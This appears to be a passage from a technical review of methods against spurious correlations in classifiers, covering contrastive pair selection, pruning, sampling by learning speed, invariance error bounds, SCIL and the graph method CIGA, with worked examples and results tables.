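Their method, PruSC, uses the trained model's embeddings instead. On CelebA, the researchers sorted the embeddings into eight clusters and found that 97.3% of images had the most common gender in their cluster, although the model was trained only on hair colour labels. For each anchor, PruSC takes positives with the same label from other clusters and negatives from the anchor's own cluster. The negatives can have any label, because a cluster made up almost entirely of one class has too few examples of another.

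PruSC freezes the network's weights rather than retraining it from scratch, and uses the contrastive loss, together with cross-entropy and a penalty on the number of connections, to learn which connections to remove. After removing about half of them, it briefly trains the remaining network on a balanced subset of the data, again chosen using the clusters.

Both stages are necessary. On CelebA, in a smaller network, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%. This fell to 41.8% without the contrastive loss during pruning and to 43.7% without the final training. Using the contrastive loss in the final training as well as in pruning lowered it to 67.7%.

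A simpler remedy keeps the whole network and retrains only its last layer on data with balanced groups. The reasoning is that ERM often learns the stable feature too, but gives the spurious one too much weight in the final decision. Le and colleagues tested two versions, one with true labels for the spurious feature and one with the subset that PruSC uses. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | Skin images | Waterbirds |
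|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| Last layer retrained on PruSC's subset | 67.7% | 48.8% | 75.5% |
| PruSC | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Last layer retrained with true spurious labels | 88.3% | 77.7% | 91.5% |

PruSC is clearly better than retraining the last layer when the spurious feature is unlabelled. If labels are available, retraining does about as well on two datasets and 9 points better on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues also cite an experiment in which retraining the last layer on a class-balanced part of the Waterbirds validation set gave 92.6%. That set has no spurious correlation, because land and water backgrounds are equally common in each class. A small amount of clean data can therefore help more than a sophisticated choice of pairs.

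The skin images show that PruSC can help with a group that is missing from training. Nearly half of the benign images include a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers digitally added patches to malignant images to create the missing group for evaluation. PruSC may work here because benign images with and without patches can serve as positives for each other, which teaches the network to ignore patches in general.

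Using clusters also means that nobody has to name the spurious feature. On CelebA, PruSC improved accuracy on the rarest group for all six attributes tested, including make-up and age. For the beard attribute, it raised this accuracy from 42.3% to 92.1%.

However, a cluster can also represent a real subtype of the class. The method cannot distinguish a subtype from a stain, so if two types of tumour form separate clusters, it will treat them as positives and pull them together, which would encourage class collapse.

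### Sampling by learning speed

Self-supervised training has no class labels, so the methods above can't choose its pairs. One option is to fill each batch with examples that share the spurious feature, such as slides with the same stain. This leads the network to discard the feature, but it again requires knowing what the feature is.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, look for a substitute in how quickly the network learns each example. They measure this by the similarity between the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image, averaged over recent passes through the data. In their experiments, the similarity rose faster for examples that fit the spurious correlation than for those that went against it. Their method, LA-SSL, therefore draws slowly learned examples more often, giving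 an example with speed s the weight:

h(s) = max(0, s* − γ(s − s*))

Here s* is a threshold, set at a chosen percentile of the speeds, and γ controls how strongly the method favours slow examples. With s* = 0.6 and γ = 2, an example with a speed of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, one at 0.7 gets 0.4, and one at 0.9 or more gets zero. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of drawing that example.

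The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding a type of visual noise to each image. In the training set, most images of a class had the same type of noise, while in the test set the type was random. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on the embeddings.

| Training images with their class's usual noise | SimCLR | SimCLR with LA-SSL |
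|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44.1% | 48.0% |
| 98% | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| 99% | 29.7% | 31.6% |
| 99.5% | 23.0% | 24.2% |

The gains are consistent but small, and they shrink as the correlation gets stronger. On CelebA, the share of blond men that the classifier identified rose only from 37.2% to 38.9%. The training method mattered more than the sampling. DINO, a self-supervised method that does not use negatives, scored 52.8% at the 95% level without LA-SSL.

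One reason to expect modest results from LA-SSL is that the positive is still another copy of the anchor. The method changes which images appear in the batch but never pairs two different images that differ in the spurious feature. An image may also be slow to learn because it is blurred or unusual, and drawing it more often then does nothing about the spurious correlation.

### Weighting pairs in medical images

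*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small amount of expert input instead of relying on a biased model. For each dataset, an expert picks 20 images with the spurious feature and 20 without it, divided equally between the classes. The method averages the embeddings of each set, then labels each remaining training image according to which average is closer.

Two of their three datasets are medical. In one, chest X-rays show either a collapsed lung or no abnormality, and the spurious feature is a medical device such as a chest tube. In the other, the task is to recognise malignant skin lesions, and the spurious feature is a ruler in the picture. The third dataset is Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background. The quality of the inferred labels varied. Given a random image with the feature and one without it, the method ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time for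 devices, 95% for backgrounds and 81% for rulers.

SpurCon divides the positives into three sets and gives each set a different weight:

- weight 4 for images of the same patient, with the same diagnosis but a different spurious label
- weight 2 for images of the same patient, with the same diagnosis and the same spurious label
- weight 1 for images of other patients with the same diagnosis

Each weight applies to the average over a set, so a pair in a small set counts for more. If an anchor has 2 positives in the first set and 100 in the third, each positive in the first set has a weight of 2 and each in the third has a weight of 0.01. Two X-rays of one patient, taken with and without a chest tube, come close to a controlled comparison because the patient's anatomy stays largely the same. For Waterbirds, the researchers used the bird's species in place of the patient.

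The method freezes a large pretrained encoder and trains only a small network on top of it. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, then makes the prediction from that network's output. As in Correct-n-Contrast, the classifier uses the same vectors the loss was computed on.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The second row is logistic regression directly on the encoder's embeddings, with more weight on examples from rare groups. SpurCon's inferred labels define the groups.

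| Method | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression, rare groups weighted more | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.5% | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 82.2% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

SpurCon ranks first on all three datasets, but the comparison with the second row is the most informative because both use the same encoder and the same inferred labels. On chest X-rays, weighting the rare groups accounts for 35 points of the improvement and the contrastive loss for only 2. On skin images, the contrastive loss adds about 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. Last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice used a different network, which may explain part of their lower performance.

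The weights matter most in an artificial dataset of shapes on striped or dotted backgrounds, where Nadir and colleagues used true labels for the background. Worst-group accuracy was 61.2% with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss and 60.3% with equal weights for the three sets. Raising only the first set's weight gave 78.5%, and the full scheme gave 80.7%. This agrees with the Colored MNIST calculation, since the first set contains the pairs that differ in the spurious feature.

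The contribution of same-patient pairs is less clear in the medical datasets. On skin images, raising the weight of the first set from 4 to 50,000 changed worst-group validation accuracy by only 0.2 points, possibly because few such pairs appeared in a batch. According to the inferred labels, only 523 of the 27,403 X-rays used for training go against the correlation between devices and collapsed lungs. For both medical datasets, the researchers therefore filled each batch with images from every group instead of putting images of the same patient together.

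Wrong labels reduce the benefit here too. Corrupting 20% of the experts' labels for the skin images lowered worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 58.9%, about the same as weighted logistic regression with uncorrupted labels. Corrupting 20% of the inferred labels lowered it to 54.7%.

### Is similarity within a class the right target?

All the methods that use class labels try to make examples of the same class look alike across environments. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) show in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* that a model can achieve this exactly and still fail in a new environment.

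In their example, the label depends only on a stable quantity c and is positive when c is zero or more. The model receives two measurements. The first is c plus an offset that depends on the environment, and the second is the offset itself. For instance, c could be the severity of a disease and the offset could be a scanner's brightness setting.

| Environment | Offset | c, positive cases | c, negative cases | First measurement, positive cases | First measurement, negative cases |
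|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, the first measurement has the same distribution in both training environments, because the difference in offset cancels the difference in patients. A model that classifies a case as positive when this measurement is at least 1.5 makes no errors in training. In the test environment it detects only a quarter of the positive cases, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%. Subtracting the second measurement from the first recovers c and gives 100% accuracy. But c has a different distribution in each training environment, so a penalty on differences within a class would penalise the model that correctly uses c.

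Mahajan and colleagues propose comparing inputs from the same object across environments, not just inputs from the same class. An object is a set of inputs with the same stable features, such as photographs of one person from different angles. In the example, two patients with the same severity should get the same embedding whichever scanner took the image, but patients with the same diagnosis and different severities need not. SpurCon follows a similar principle by pairing images from one patient.

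Most datasets don't record which examples show the same object, so the MatchDG algorithm estimates the matches. It starts with random pairs of the same class from different environments and trains an encoder on them with a contrastive loss. At regular intervals, it replaces each positive with the nearest example of the same class from another environment. It then trains a classifier with a penalty on the distance between the matched examples.

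The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, with the angle of rotation as the environment. They trained on digits rotated by 30° and 45° and tested on digits at 0° and 90°. ERM scored 59.7%, random pairs of the same class 63.8%, MatchDG 69.7%, and the true matches 80.4%. Better matches help, but MatchDG finds only some of the true ones. In a version with more training angles, 29% of its matches were correct.

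The chest X-ray task was to detect pneumonia in images from a source not used in training. The researchers shifted all the healthy training images downwards to create a spurious correlation. MatchDG beat ERM by 3 points on one of the three sources, lost by 2 points on another and tied on the third. Matching random pairs of the same class did nearly 6 points worse than ERM on one source. A hybrid that also matched altered copies of the same image, which are known to show the same object, beat ERM by 9 and 4 points on two sources and tied on the third.

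MatchDG chooses positives that are already close in the encoder's representation, whereas Correct-n-Contrast chooses positives that a biased model classifies differently. With rotated digits, any match from another environment differs in angle, so choosing the nearest one is safe. With Colored MNIST, an encoder that relies on colour would tend to match a red digit with another red digit, which would reinforce that reliance.

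Another objection is that paired examples can be too different. Yao, Bai and colleagues (2022) found in *PCL* that applying the supervised contrastive loss directly did not help models generalise to new environments. They argue that the gap between environments can be so large that forcing individual examples together harms generalisation. Their method compares each example with a proxy, a learned vector that represents a class, instead of with other examples.

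Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, also found that directly adding a contrastive loss makes generalisation worse, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied the self-supervised loss and blamed the lack of links between examples of the same class in different environments. They constructed an artificial example in which an encoder minimises the loss in one environment but has 0% accuracy in another. Stronger alterations, which made the two environments overlap, raised this accuracy to 100%. Their method therefore adds positives from other environments, stronger alterations and a term that keeps the embeddings close to those of a pretrained model. It outperformed earlier methods on five benchmarks.

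The two findings are compatible because one concerns pairs that are too far apart and the other concerns the absence of such pairs. Keeping the embeddings close to those of a pretrained model may also make distant pairs less harmful, since Wei and colleagues observed that such a model already places examples of a class from different environments in connected regions. It is uncertain how far either result applies to spurious features because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the environment in standard benchmarks of this kind has little correlation with the class. A model may fail on sketches because it was trained only on photographs and cartoons, even if it never used the style of the picture to predict the label.

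## How much accuracy does invariance cost?

Making a model's predictions independent of the environment reduces accuracy whenever the label is more common in one environment than in another. No training method, contrastive or otherwise, can reduce this loss below a certain minimum. Requiring invariance only within each class avoids this minimum loss.

### The error bound

Suppose 30% of the slides from hospital A and 60% of the slides from hospital B show a tumour. If a model's predictions are independent of the hospital, it must report tumours in the same share of slides, q, at both. Each mistake changes the reported share by only one slide, so a hospital's error rate is at least the difference between q and the true share. With true shares p₀ and p₁:

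error₀ + error₁ ≥ |q − p₀| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

| Share of slides reported as tumours | Lowest possible error, hospital A | Lowest possible error, hospital B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The two hospitals' error rates always sum to at least 30 points, so at least one of them is 15% or more. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this bound for groups of people, such as men and women, but the mathematics is the same for hospitals. The paper also covers approximate independence. If the shares reported at the two hospitals may differ by 10 points, the lowest possible sum falls from 30 points to 20.

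The average error over all slides can hide a large loss of accuracy at one hospital. If hospital B supplies only 10% of the slides, a model that reports tumours in 30% of slides at every hospital can have an average error of 3% but an error of 30% at hospital B.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off by predicting whether people in US census data earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They trained a network together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the person's sex from the first network's embedding, and rewarded the first network for making the adversary fail.

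| Strength of the adversarial term | Difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn $50,000 | Sum of the error rates for men and women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0% |

Most of the independence here came with little added error, because the original network already made more errors than the bound requires. The final increase in strength added 6.5 points of error and almost no further independence.

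Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derived a similar limit for the cross-entropy loss and applied it to models that must work in new environments. In that setting, the bound concerns errors in the training environments, so it helps explain why invariance can lower in-distribution accuracy but does not rule out higher accuracy in new environments.

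### Invariance can fail even with equal label rates

When two environments have the same label rates, the bound is zero, but matching their embeddings can still cause errors. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example with a single measurement. In the first environment, the measurement lies between −1 and 0, and cases above −0.5 are positive. In the second, it lies between 1 and 2, and cases below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every case correctly in both environments.

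Adding 1 to every measurement in the first environment and subtracting 1 from every measurement in the second leaves both sets spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the measurements can no longer be used to identify the environment. But the positive cases are in the upper half of the range in one environment and the lower half in the other. Any rule that classifies a value correctly in one environment therefore misclassifies it in the other, so the two error rates always sum to 100%.

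The same researchers trained networks adversarially on one set of digit images and tested them on another. Test accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to the digits occurring at different rates in the two sets. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine invariant embeddings with low training error "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ.

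### Why invariance within each class escapes the bound

If 30% of slides at hospital A and 60% at hospital B contain tumours, a perfect detector reports tumours at those same rates. Its predictions therefore depend on the hospital, but only because the patients differ. Among slides with tumours, its output is the same at both hospitals, and the same is true among healthy slides.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proposed training for this weaker kind of invariance. It allows the reported shares to differ by as much as the true shares do, which reduces the lower limit on the errors to zero. Low error is then possible but not guaranteed, since a model that gives every slide the same answer is also invariant within each class. The model must also have low rates of missed tumours and false alarms. If those rates are low and the same at both hospitals,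 the error is low at each, whatever the share of tumours.

A model cannot have both kinds of invariance and remain useful. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that if label rates differ, features that are invariant both overall and within each class contain no information about the label. They also calculated how much invariance a useful model has to give up. For a yes-or-no prediction, the limit is:

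signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₀ − p₁|

- The signal is the share of tumours detected minus the share of healthy slides wrongly reported as tumours.
- ε is the difference between the shares of slides reported as tumours at the two hospitals.
- ρ is the larger of two differences between the hospitals, one in the detection rate and one in the false alarm rate.

A detector that finds 90% of tumours and raises false alarms on 10% of healthy slides has a signal of 80 points. If the two hospitals' tumour rates differ by 30 points, ε and ρ must sum to at least 24 points. If the detector has the same detection and false-alarm rates at both hospitals, ρ is zero and it reports tumours in 34% and 58% of slides, a difference of exactly 24 points.

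Existing methods often fall short of this limit. Matsui Smola and Smola tested three methods on two income datasets and one reoffending dataset, and most of the resulting models had much less signal than the limit allows.

The supervised contrastive loss favours invariance within each class. As the previous section showed, this can fail when patients within a class also differ between environments. Penalising all information about the environment is a different requirement, and the error bound applies to it.

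### How SCIL works

Supervised Contrastive Invariance Learning (SCIL) combines a supervised contrastive loss with such a penalty. Makino and colleagues first presented it in 2025 as *Supervised Contrastive Block Disentanglement*, and have since revised both the name and the claims. Instead of choosing special pairs, the method uses the ordinary ones and labels for the environment. It learns two embeddings of each image, each with its own encoder and projection head. The first should contain what matters for the label, and the second should contain the effects of the environment. The training objective has three terms:

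loss = L_label + L_env + α · L_inv

- **L_label** is the supervised contrastive loss on the first embedding, with images of the same class as positives.
- **L_env** is the same loss on the second embedding, with images from the same environment as positives. In the digit experiment, positives had to share both the class and the environment.
- **L_inv** is a penalty on environmental information in the first embedding, and α sets its strength.

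The penalty uses the fraction inside the logarithm of the contrastive loss, which works like the probability Pᵢⱼ of picking image j as the match for anchor i. In a batch of B images, the penalty for one anchor is:

(1 / B) · | Σₛ log Pᵢₛ − Σₒ log Pᵢₒ |

The first sum covers the other images from the anchor's environment, and the second covers images from all other environments. Training averages the penalty over all anchors. If images from the same hospital cluster together, the probabilities in the first sum tend to be higher. The penalty is meant to break up such clusters and mix images from different hospitals. Adversarial training has a similar aim, but it needs a second network to predict the environment, and training two networks against each other is difficult.

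The first version also trained a decoder to rebuild images from the two embeddings. Swapping the first embedding between two coloured digits changed the digit and kept the colour, while swapping the second did the reverse. The encoders were not trained on the decoder's errors, so the decoder illustrates what the embeddings contain but did not help to separate them.

No term in the objective links the two embeddings, so the second cannot directly remove anything from the first. Consistent with this, the revised paper reports similar results on coloured digits without the second embedding, and the same pattern on tissue images, with more variation between runs.

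### What the penalty controls

The first version describes the two embeddings as independent and the penalty as removing the environment's influence from the first embedding. The revised version includes a proof of a weaker guarantee. If a batch contains as many images from the anchor's environment as from others, the penalty is zero exactly when the anchor is, on average, equally similar to both groups.

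Equal averages do not imply independence. Suppose embeddings lie on a circle, with half of hospital A's images at the top and half at the bottom, and hospital B's images split between the left and the right. In a large batch, every anchor has an average similarity of about zero to both groups, so the penalty is almost zero even though an image's position always identifies its hospital.

Because the penalty compares sums, it does not favour equal averages when the groups differ in size. If a batch of 2,048 images comes evenly from 34 environments, each anchor has about 59 other images from its own environment and 1,988 from different ones. A perfectly mixed embedding would still incur a large penalty, which training could lower by making images from the same environment less alike than images from different ones.

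The penalty can also conflict with predicting the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of slides from hospitals A and B, and a network places all tumour slides at one point and all healthy slides at the opposite point. This network classifies perfectly and treats each class identically at both hospitals. But a tumour slide has an average similarity of −0.4 to the slides from hospital A, where 30% are tumours, and 0.2 to those from hospital B, where 60% are. The penalty is therefore above zero, and the network can reduce it only by separating the classes less cleanly or treating the hospitals differently.

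Another weakness is that the penalty in the digit and tissue experiments applies to the projection head's output, not to the encoder's output. The classifier uses the encoder's output, which may still contain environmental information.

The revised paper is also more cautious about its evidence. Its two-dimensional map of the digit embeddings shows the two training environments overlapping across much of the space when α is 192. According to the caption, the map does not establish independence or the complete removal of environmental information, and the grouping by digit is visible but incomplete.

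### Results on digits and tissue

Makino and colleagues tested the method on their ten-digit Colored MNIST and on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of breast tissue images from five hospitals. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy, with the standard deviation over ten runs. CORAL aligns the correlations between features across environments, DANN uses an adversary, and Fish aligns the training gradients from different environments. The last row gives results for a variational autoencoder the researchers built for comparison.

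| Method | Ten-digit Colored MNIST | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| SCIL, α = 0 | 25.5% ± 3.0 | 61.9% ± 3.8 |
| SCIL, α = 192 | 82.9% ± 12.1 | 72.7% ± 3.0 |
| ERM | 37.8% ± 2.6 | 65.8% ± 4.9 |
| CORAL | 37.6% ± 3.6 | 59.5% ± 7.7 |
| DANN | 39.0% ± 4.5 | 55.2% ± 6.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 37.0% ± 4.2 | 66.3% ± 2.1 |
| Fish | 48.2% ± 3.5 | 49.1% ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO | 35.0% ± 2.9 | 68.4% ± 7.3 |
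| Variational autoencoder | 52.1% ± 37.6 | 52.0% ± 2.0 |

Without the penalty, the supervised contrastive loss did worse than ERM on both datasets. Raising α steadily improved test accuracy and lowered accuracy on new images from the training environments. This is good evidence that the penalty changes what the network relies on.

The comparison with other methods is weaker evidence. For those methods, the researchers chose the settings that gave the best in-distribution accuracy. This rule lowered the score of Fish, whose published result on Camelyon17 relied on a setting chosen for its test accuracy. For SCIL, they reported results with α at both 0 and 192 instead of applying the rule, because it would have picked 0, which leaves SCIL behind ERM. The paper's first version says that SCIL significantly outperforms every other method, but SCIL's 4.3-point lead over Group DRO on Camelyon17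 is smaller than the variation between Group DRO's runs.

The digit result also depends on how the researchers coloured the images. In one training environment every digit is red, from pure red for zero to almost white for nine. In the other every digit is green, from almost white for zero to pure green for nine. A very pale digit is a nine in the first environment and a zero in the second, so a network has to know the environment to read the digit from the shade. If the penalty hides whether an image is red or green, the shade at best narrows the digit down to two candidates.

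The original two-label Colored MNIST lacks this property. About half of the images are red in each training environment, so colour alone gives no information about which environment an image came from. In a large, balanced batch, the penalty on an embedding that stores only colour would be almost zero, however high α is. SCIL's success on the ten-digit version is therefore no reason to expect it to succeed on the original.

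### When in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy conflict

Makino and colleagues expect SCIL to help only when relying on spurious features raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers out-of-distribution accuracy. To check for this conflict, they train many ERM models with different settings and compare the two accuracies. If the models that do best in the training environments tend to do worse in a new one, there is reliance on spurious features for SCIL's penalty to remove.

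Both datasets in the table show this pattern. The researchers chose Camelyon17 partly because *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney et al., 2024) had reported a particularly clear conflict in that dataset.

Such conflicts appear to be rare. According to Makino and colleagues, *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel et al., 2022) found across 172 datasets that the two accuracies usually rise together. When they do, the model that does best in the training environments is also a good choice for new ones, and ERM is hard to beat. The datasets were built with visibly different training and test environments, so a visible difference is not enough to create a conflict.

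SCIL did not help on PACS and VLCS, two standard benchmarks where the accuracies rise together. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Each of the eight environments served in turn as the test environment, and a higher α did not improve test accuracy in any of them. With α at 0, SCIL averaged 83.9% on PACS and 77.0% on VLCS, compared with 85.7% and 77.4% for ERM.

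To check whether invariance conflicts with accuracy, a developer needs labelled data from at least one environment outside the training set. Pooled training accuracy alone cannot show whether a dataset resembles Camelyon17 or PACS.

### Cell images

The largest experiment instead concerns how cells change in appearance when biologists switch off or alter their genes. The dataset has 26 million photographs of single cells, covering 5,050 genetic perturbations (one of them a control) and 34 wells from one laboratory. Small differences between wells, such as the delay between staining one well and the next, can change the brightness of the images and look like an effect of the gene. SCIL used the perturbation as the label and the well as the environment, with α set to 1.

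To measure biological information, Makino and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all cells with the same altered gene, then used a reference database to check whether genes with similar averages belong to the same protein complex. To measure leftover effects of the well, they trained logistic regression to predict the well from a cell's embedding. With a good method, genes with similar averages should tend to share a complex, and the regression should predict the well poorly.

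SCIL came first on both, ahead of three variational autoencoders and CellProfiler, a widely used program that computes several thousand expert-designed features. CellProfiler is a demanding comparison because its features had already been corrected for differences between wells. The evaluation in this experiment used the same vectors that the penalty acted on, which removes one of the doubts about the digit and tissue results.

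The evidence is not strong enough to support the first version's conclusion that biologists can be confident that findings from these embeddings do not come from differences between wells. Logistic regression can detect only linear traces of the well, and it would miss the arrangement on a circle described above, which the penalty can also miss. With 34 wells, the penalty also compares sums over very unequal groups. The experiment shows that the method can clean up an existing dataset, but it included no new wells and so did not test whether the method generalises to the next dataset.

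Invariance need not reduce accuracy in this setting. If each perturbation is equally common in every well, the well provides no information about the label and the error bound is zero. Experimenters can arrange this by spreading perturbations evenly over the wells, but hospitals cannot choose their patients in the same way.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Measuring accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, the usual way to choose a setting, does not work for α because the penalty lowers that accuracy in exactly the cases where it helps. Makino and colleagues call choosing settings for an unknown test environment a difficult open problem. Several alternatives avoid using test data, but Makino and colleagues did not test any of them with SCIL.

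One way to choose α is to hold out a whole environment. A developer with data from five hospitals could train on three, choose α on the fourth and use the fifth only for the final test. This requires at least three environments besides the one used for the final test, two for the penalty and one for choosing α. The ten-digit Colored MNIST has only two training environments, which is too few. The chosen α will suit new hospitals only if they differ from the training hospitals in roughly the way the fourth does.

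Another option is to decide in advance how much in-distribution accuracy to give up, for instance 2 points, and use the highest α that stays within that limit. This caps the loss of accuracy but does not show whether there is any benefit. On a dataset like PACS, the developer might lose the 2 points without gaining anything.

A third method is to measure how well a classifier can guess the environment from the embedding, and raise α until it does no better than chance. This sets α too high when label rates differ between environments. Zhao, Dan and colleagues proved that an embedding with complete information about the label must contain at least as much information about the environment as the label does. With equal numbers of slides from hospitals A and B, someone who knows only whether a slide shows a tumour can guess its hospital correctly 65% of the time, by answering B for tumours and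 A for healthy slides. If a classifier can guess the hospital from the embedding only 50% of the time, the embedding has lost some of the information needed to detect tumours.

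## How is the loss applied to subgraphs that explain a label?

CIGA (Causality Inspired Invariant Graph Learning), a graph method by Chen and colleagues, applies the contrastive loss to explanations, whereas the methods described so far apply it to embeddings of whole inputs. One network extracts the subgraph that should explain the label, and a second network predicts the label from that subgraph. The contrastive loss makes the extracted subgraphs similar within a class and dissimilar between classes. CIGA is the closest match in the literature to contrastive training of explanations.

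### How CIGA extracts an explanation

In the example of the house and the cycle, the label depends on which of the two a graph contains, and in training the house mostly appears with a hexagon. CIGA processes a graph in four steps:

1. The extractor, a graph neural network, gives every node a vector. It builds these vectors by repeatedly combining each node's vector with those of its neighbours.
2. It scores every edge between 0 and 1, according to how similar the vectors at the edge's two ends are.
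3. It keeps a fixed share of the edges, those with the highest scores.
4. The classifier, another graph neural network, predicts the label from the edges that remain.

If the extractor works, it returns the house whether or not a hexagon is attached, and the classifier never sees the hexagon.

The default implementation separates the explanation from the rest of the graph less strictly than this design, because both the classifier and the contrastive loss use node vectors from the extractor, which has already passed information between neighbours across the whole graph. The vector for a house node that touches a hexagon can therefore contain information about the hexagon. On a graph version of Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues found that this set-up easily overfitted to the spurious feature, so they gave the classifier the original node features for that dataset. Unless the classifier starts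 from the original features, leaving the hexagon out of the explanation doesn't guarantee that it has no effect on the prediction.

### The causal model

CIGA assumes that two hidden variables produce each graph. The first, C, does not depend on the environment and produces the causal subgraph, such as the house. The second, S, does depend on the environment and produces the spurious subgraph, such as the hexagon. The label depends only on C, but S can become correlated with it in two ways:

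- **Through C.** If S depends on C and the environment, then S adds nothing about the label once C is known. An example is a laboratory that attaches a hexagon to most of its houses.
- **Through the label.** If S depends on the label and the environment, it can contain information that C lacks. Colored MNIST works like this, because the colour follows the final label, including the random flips that the digit's shape cannot reveal.

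Ideally, the extractor would find the subgraph that is most informative about the label while being independent of the environment. But environment labels for graphs usually require expert knowledge and are rarely available, so CIGA needs a substitute for the independence condition.

### The objective

The substitute is agreement between graphs of the same class. The first version, CIGAv1, solves this problem:

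maximise I(Ĝ; Y), where Ĝ maximises I(Ĝ; Ĝ′ | Y) among subgraphs of size s or less

- Ĝ is the extracted subgraph, and Y is the label.
- Ĝ′ is the subgraph extracted from another graph with the same label.
- I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The "| Y" means that the label is already known.
- s is the size of the causal subgraph.

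The size limit matters because an extractor that can keep only as many edges as the house has must drop a house edge for every hexagon edge it keeps. Two graphs from different environments share the house but may not share its surroundings, so replacing house edges with hexagon edges lowers the agreement between their extracted subgraphs.

Calculating the mutual information between subgraphs takes a lot of computation, so CIGA trains on a contrastive loss, L_con, instead. L_con is essentially the supervised contrastive loss at a temperature of 1, applied to the embeddings of the extracted subgraphs.

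The objective and the loss measure different things. If two graphs are drawn independently from one class, they are independent given the label, so I(Ĝ; Ĝ′ | Y) is zero for every choice of subgraph and cannot favour the house. CIGA's proof avoids this by treating the causal parts of a pair as related beyond their label, as if both came from the same value of C. The loss does distinguish between subgraphs, because its negatives come from other classes. But it measures how well the extracted subgraphs separate the classes, which favours colour in pooled Colored MNIST.

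### Dropping the fixed size

The size of the causal subgraph is usually unknown, and without a limit the whole graph is a trivial solution. CIGAv2 removes the limit and adds a term for the remainder R, which is everything the extractor left out:

maximise I(Ĝ; Y) + I(R; Y), with I(R; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ; Y) and Ĝ chosen for agreement as before

Once the explanation contains the house, adding the hexagon to it barely helps predict the label, but adding the hexagon to the remainder would help much more. The new term therefore moves the hexagon into the remainder. The inequality keeps the house in the explanation, because the remainder may not predict the label better than the explanation does.

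The training objective is a weighted sum of three losses, L_pred + α · L_con + β · L_rest. L_pred is the classifier's error on the extracted subgraph, and L_con is the contrastive loss. L_rest is the classifier's error on the remainder of the graph, and it counts only where the extracted subgraph predicts at least as well as the remainder.

In the experiments, however, CIGAv2 kept the same fixed share of edges as CIGAv1, which was 25% for the artificial graphs and 80% for drug molecules. An explanation that contains 80% of a molecule's bonds narrows down the cause very little.

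### The assumption about variation within a class

Chen and colleagues proved that every solution of either objective gives a classifier that is safe in new environments. The proof requires equally many samples from each training environment and a generating process that can be reversed. It also requires that the causal part vary no more within a class than the spurious part does:

H(C | Y) ≤ H(S | Y)

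H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about C or S once the label is known.

Suppose every graph labelled "house" contains a house and 90% also contain a hexagon. Any two of these graphs share the house, but only some pairs share the hexagon, so the contrastive loss is lowest when the extractor picks the house.

A small example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Each graph consists of a motif (a house or a cycle) and a base (a hexagon or a grid). The two labels are equally common. The motif agrees with the label in 70% of graphs in every environment. The base agrees with it in 90% of graphs in the pooled training data but only 10% at test. The motif and base are the same size, and the extractor can keep only one. The table gives the lowest loss the extractor can reach with one negative per anchor. An embedding with no information has a loss of 0.69.

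| Piece kept | Entropy within a class | Positives that share it | Negatives that share it | Lowest contrastive loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.88 bits | 58% | 42% | 0.67 | 70% | 70% |
| Base | 0.47 bits | 82% | 18% | 0.41 | 90% | 10% |

The contrastive loss and the prediction loss are both lower for the base than for the motif, so CIGAv1 extracts the base. CIGAv2 also fails, because extracting the motif would leave the base in the remainder, where it would predict the label better than the explanation does. That would violate the inequality, which was meant to protect the causal part but here excludes it.

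Colored MNIST, the standard toy problem for spurious features, has the same structure. Its entropies are 0.81 bits for shape and 0.61 bits for colour, which violates CIGA's central assumption.

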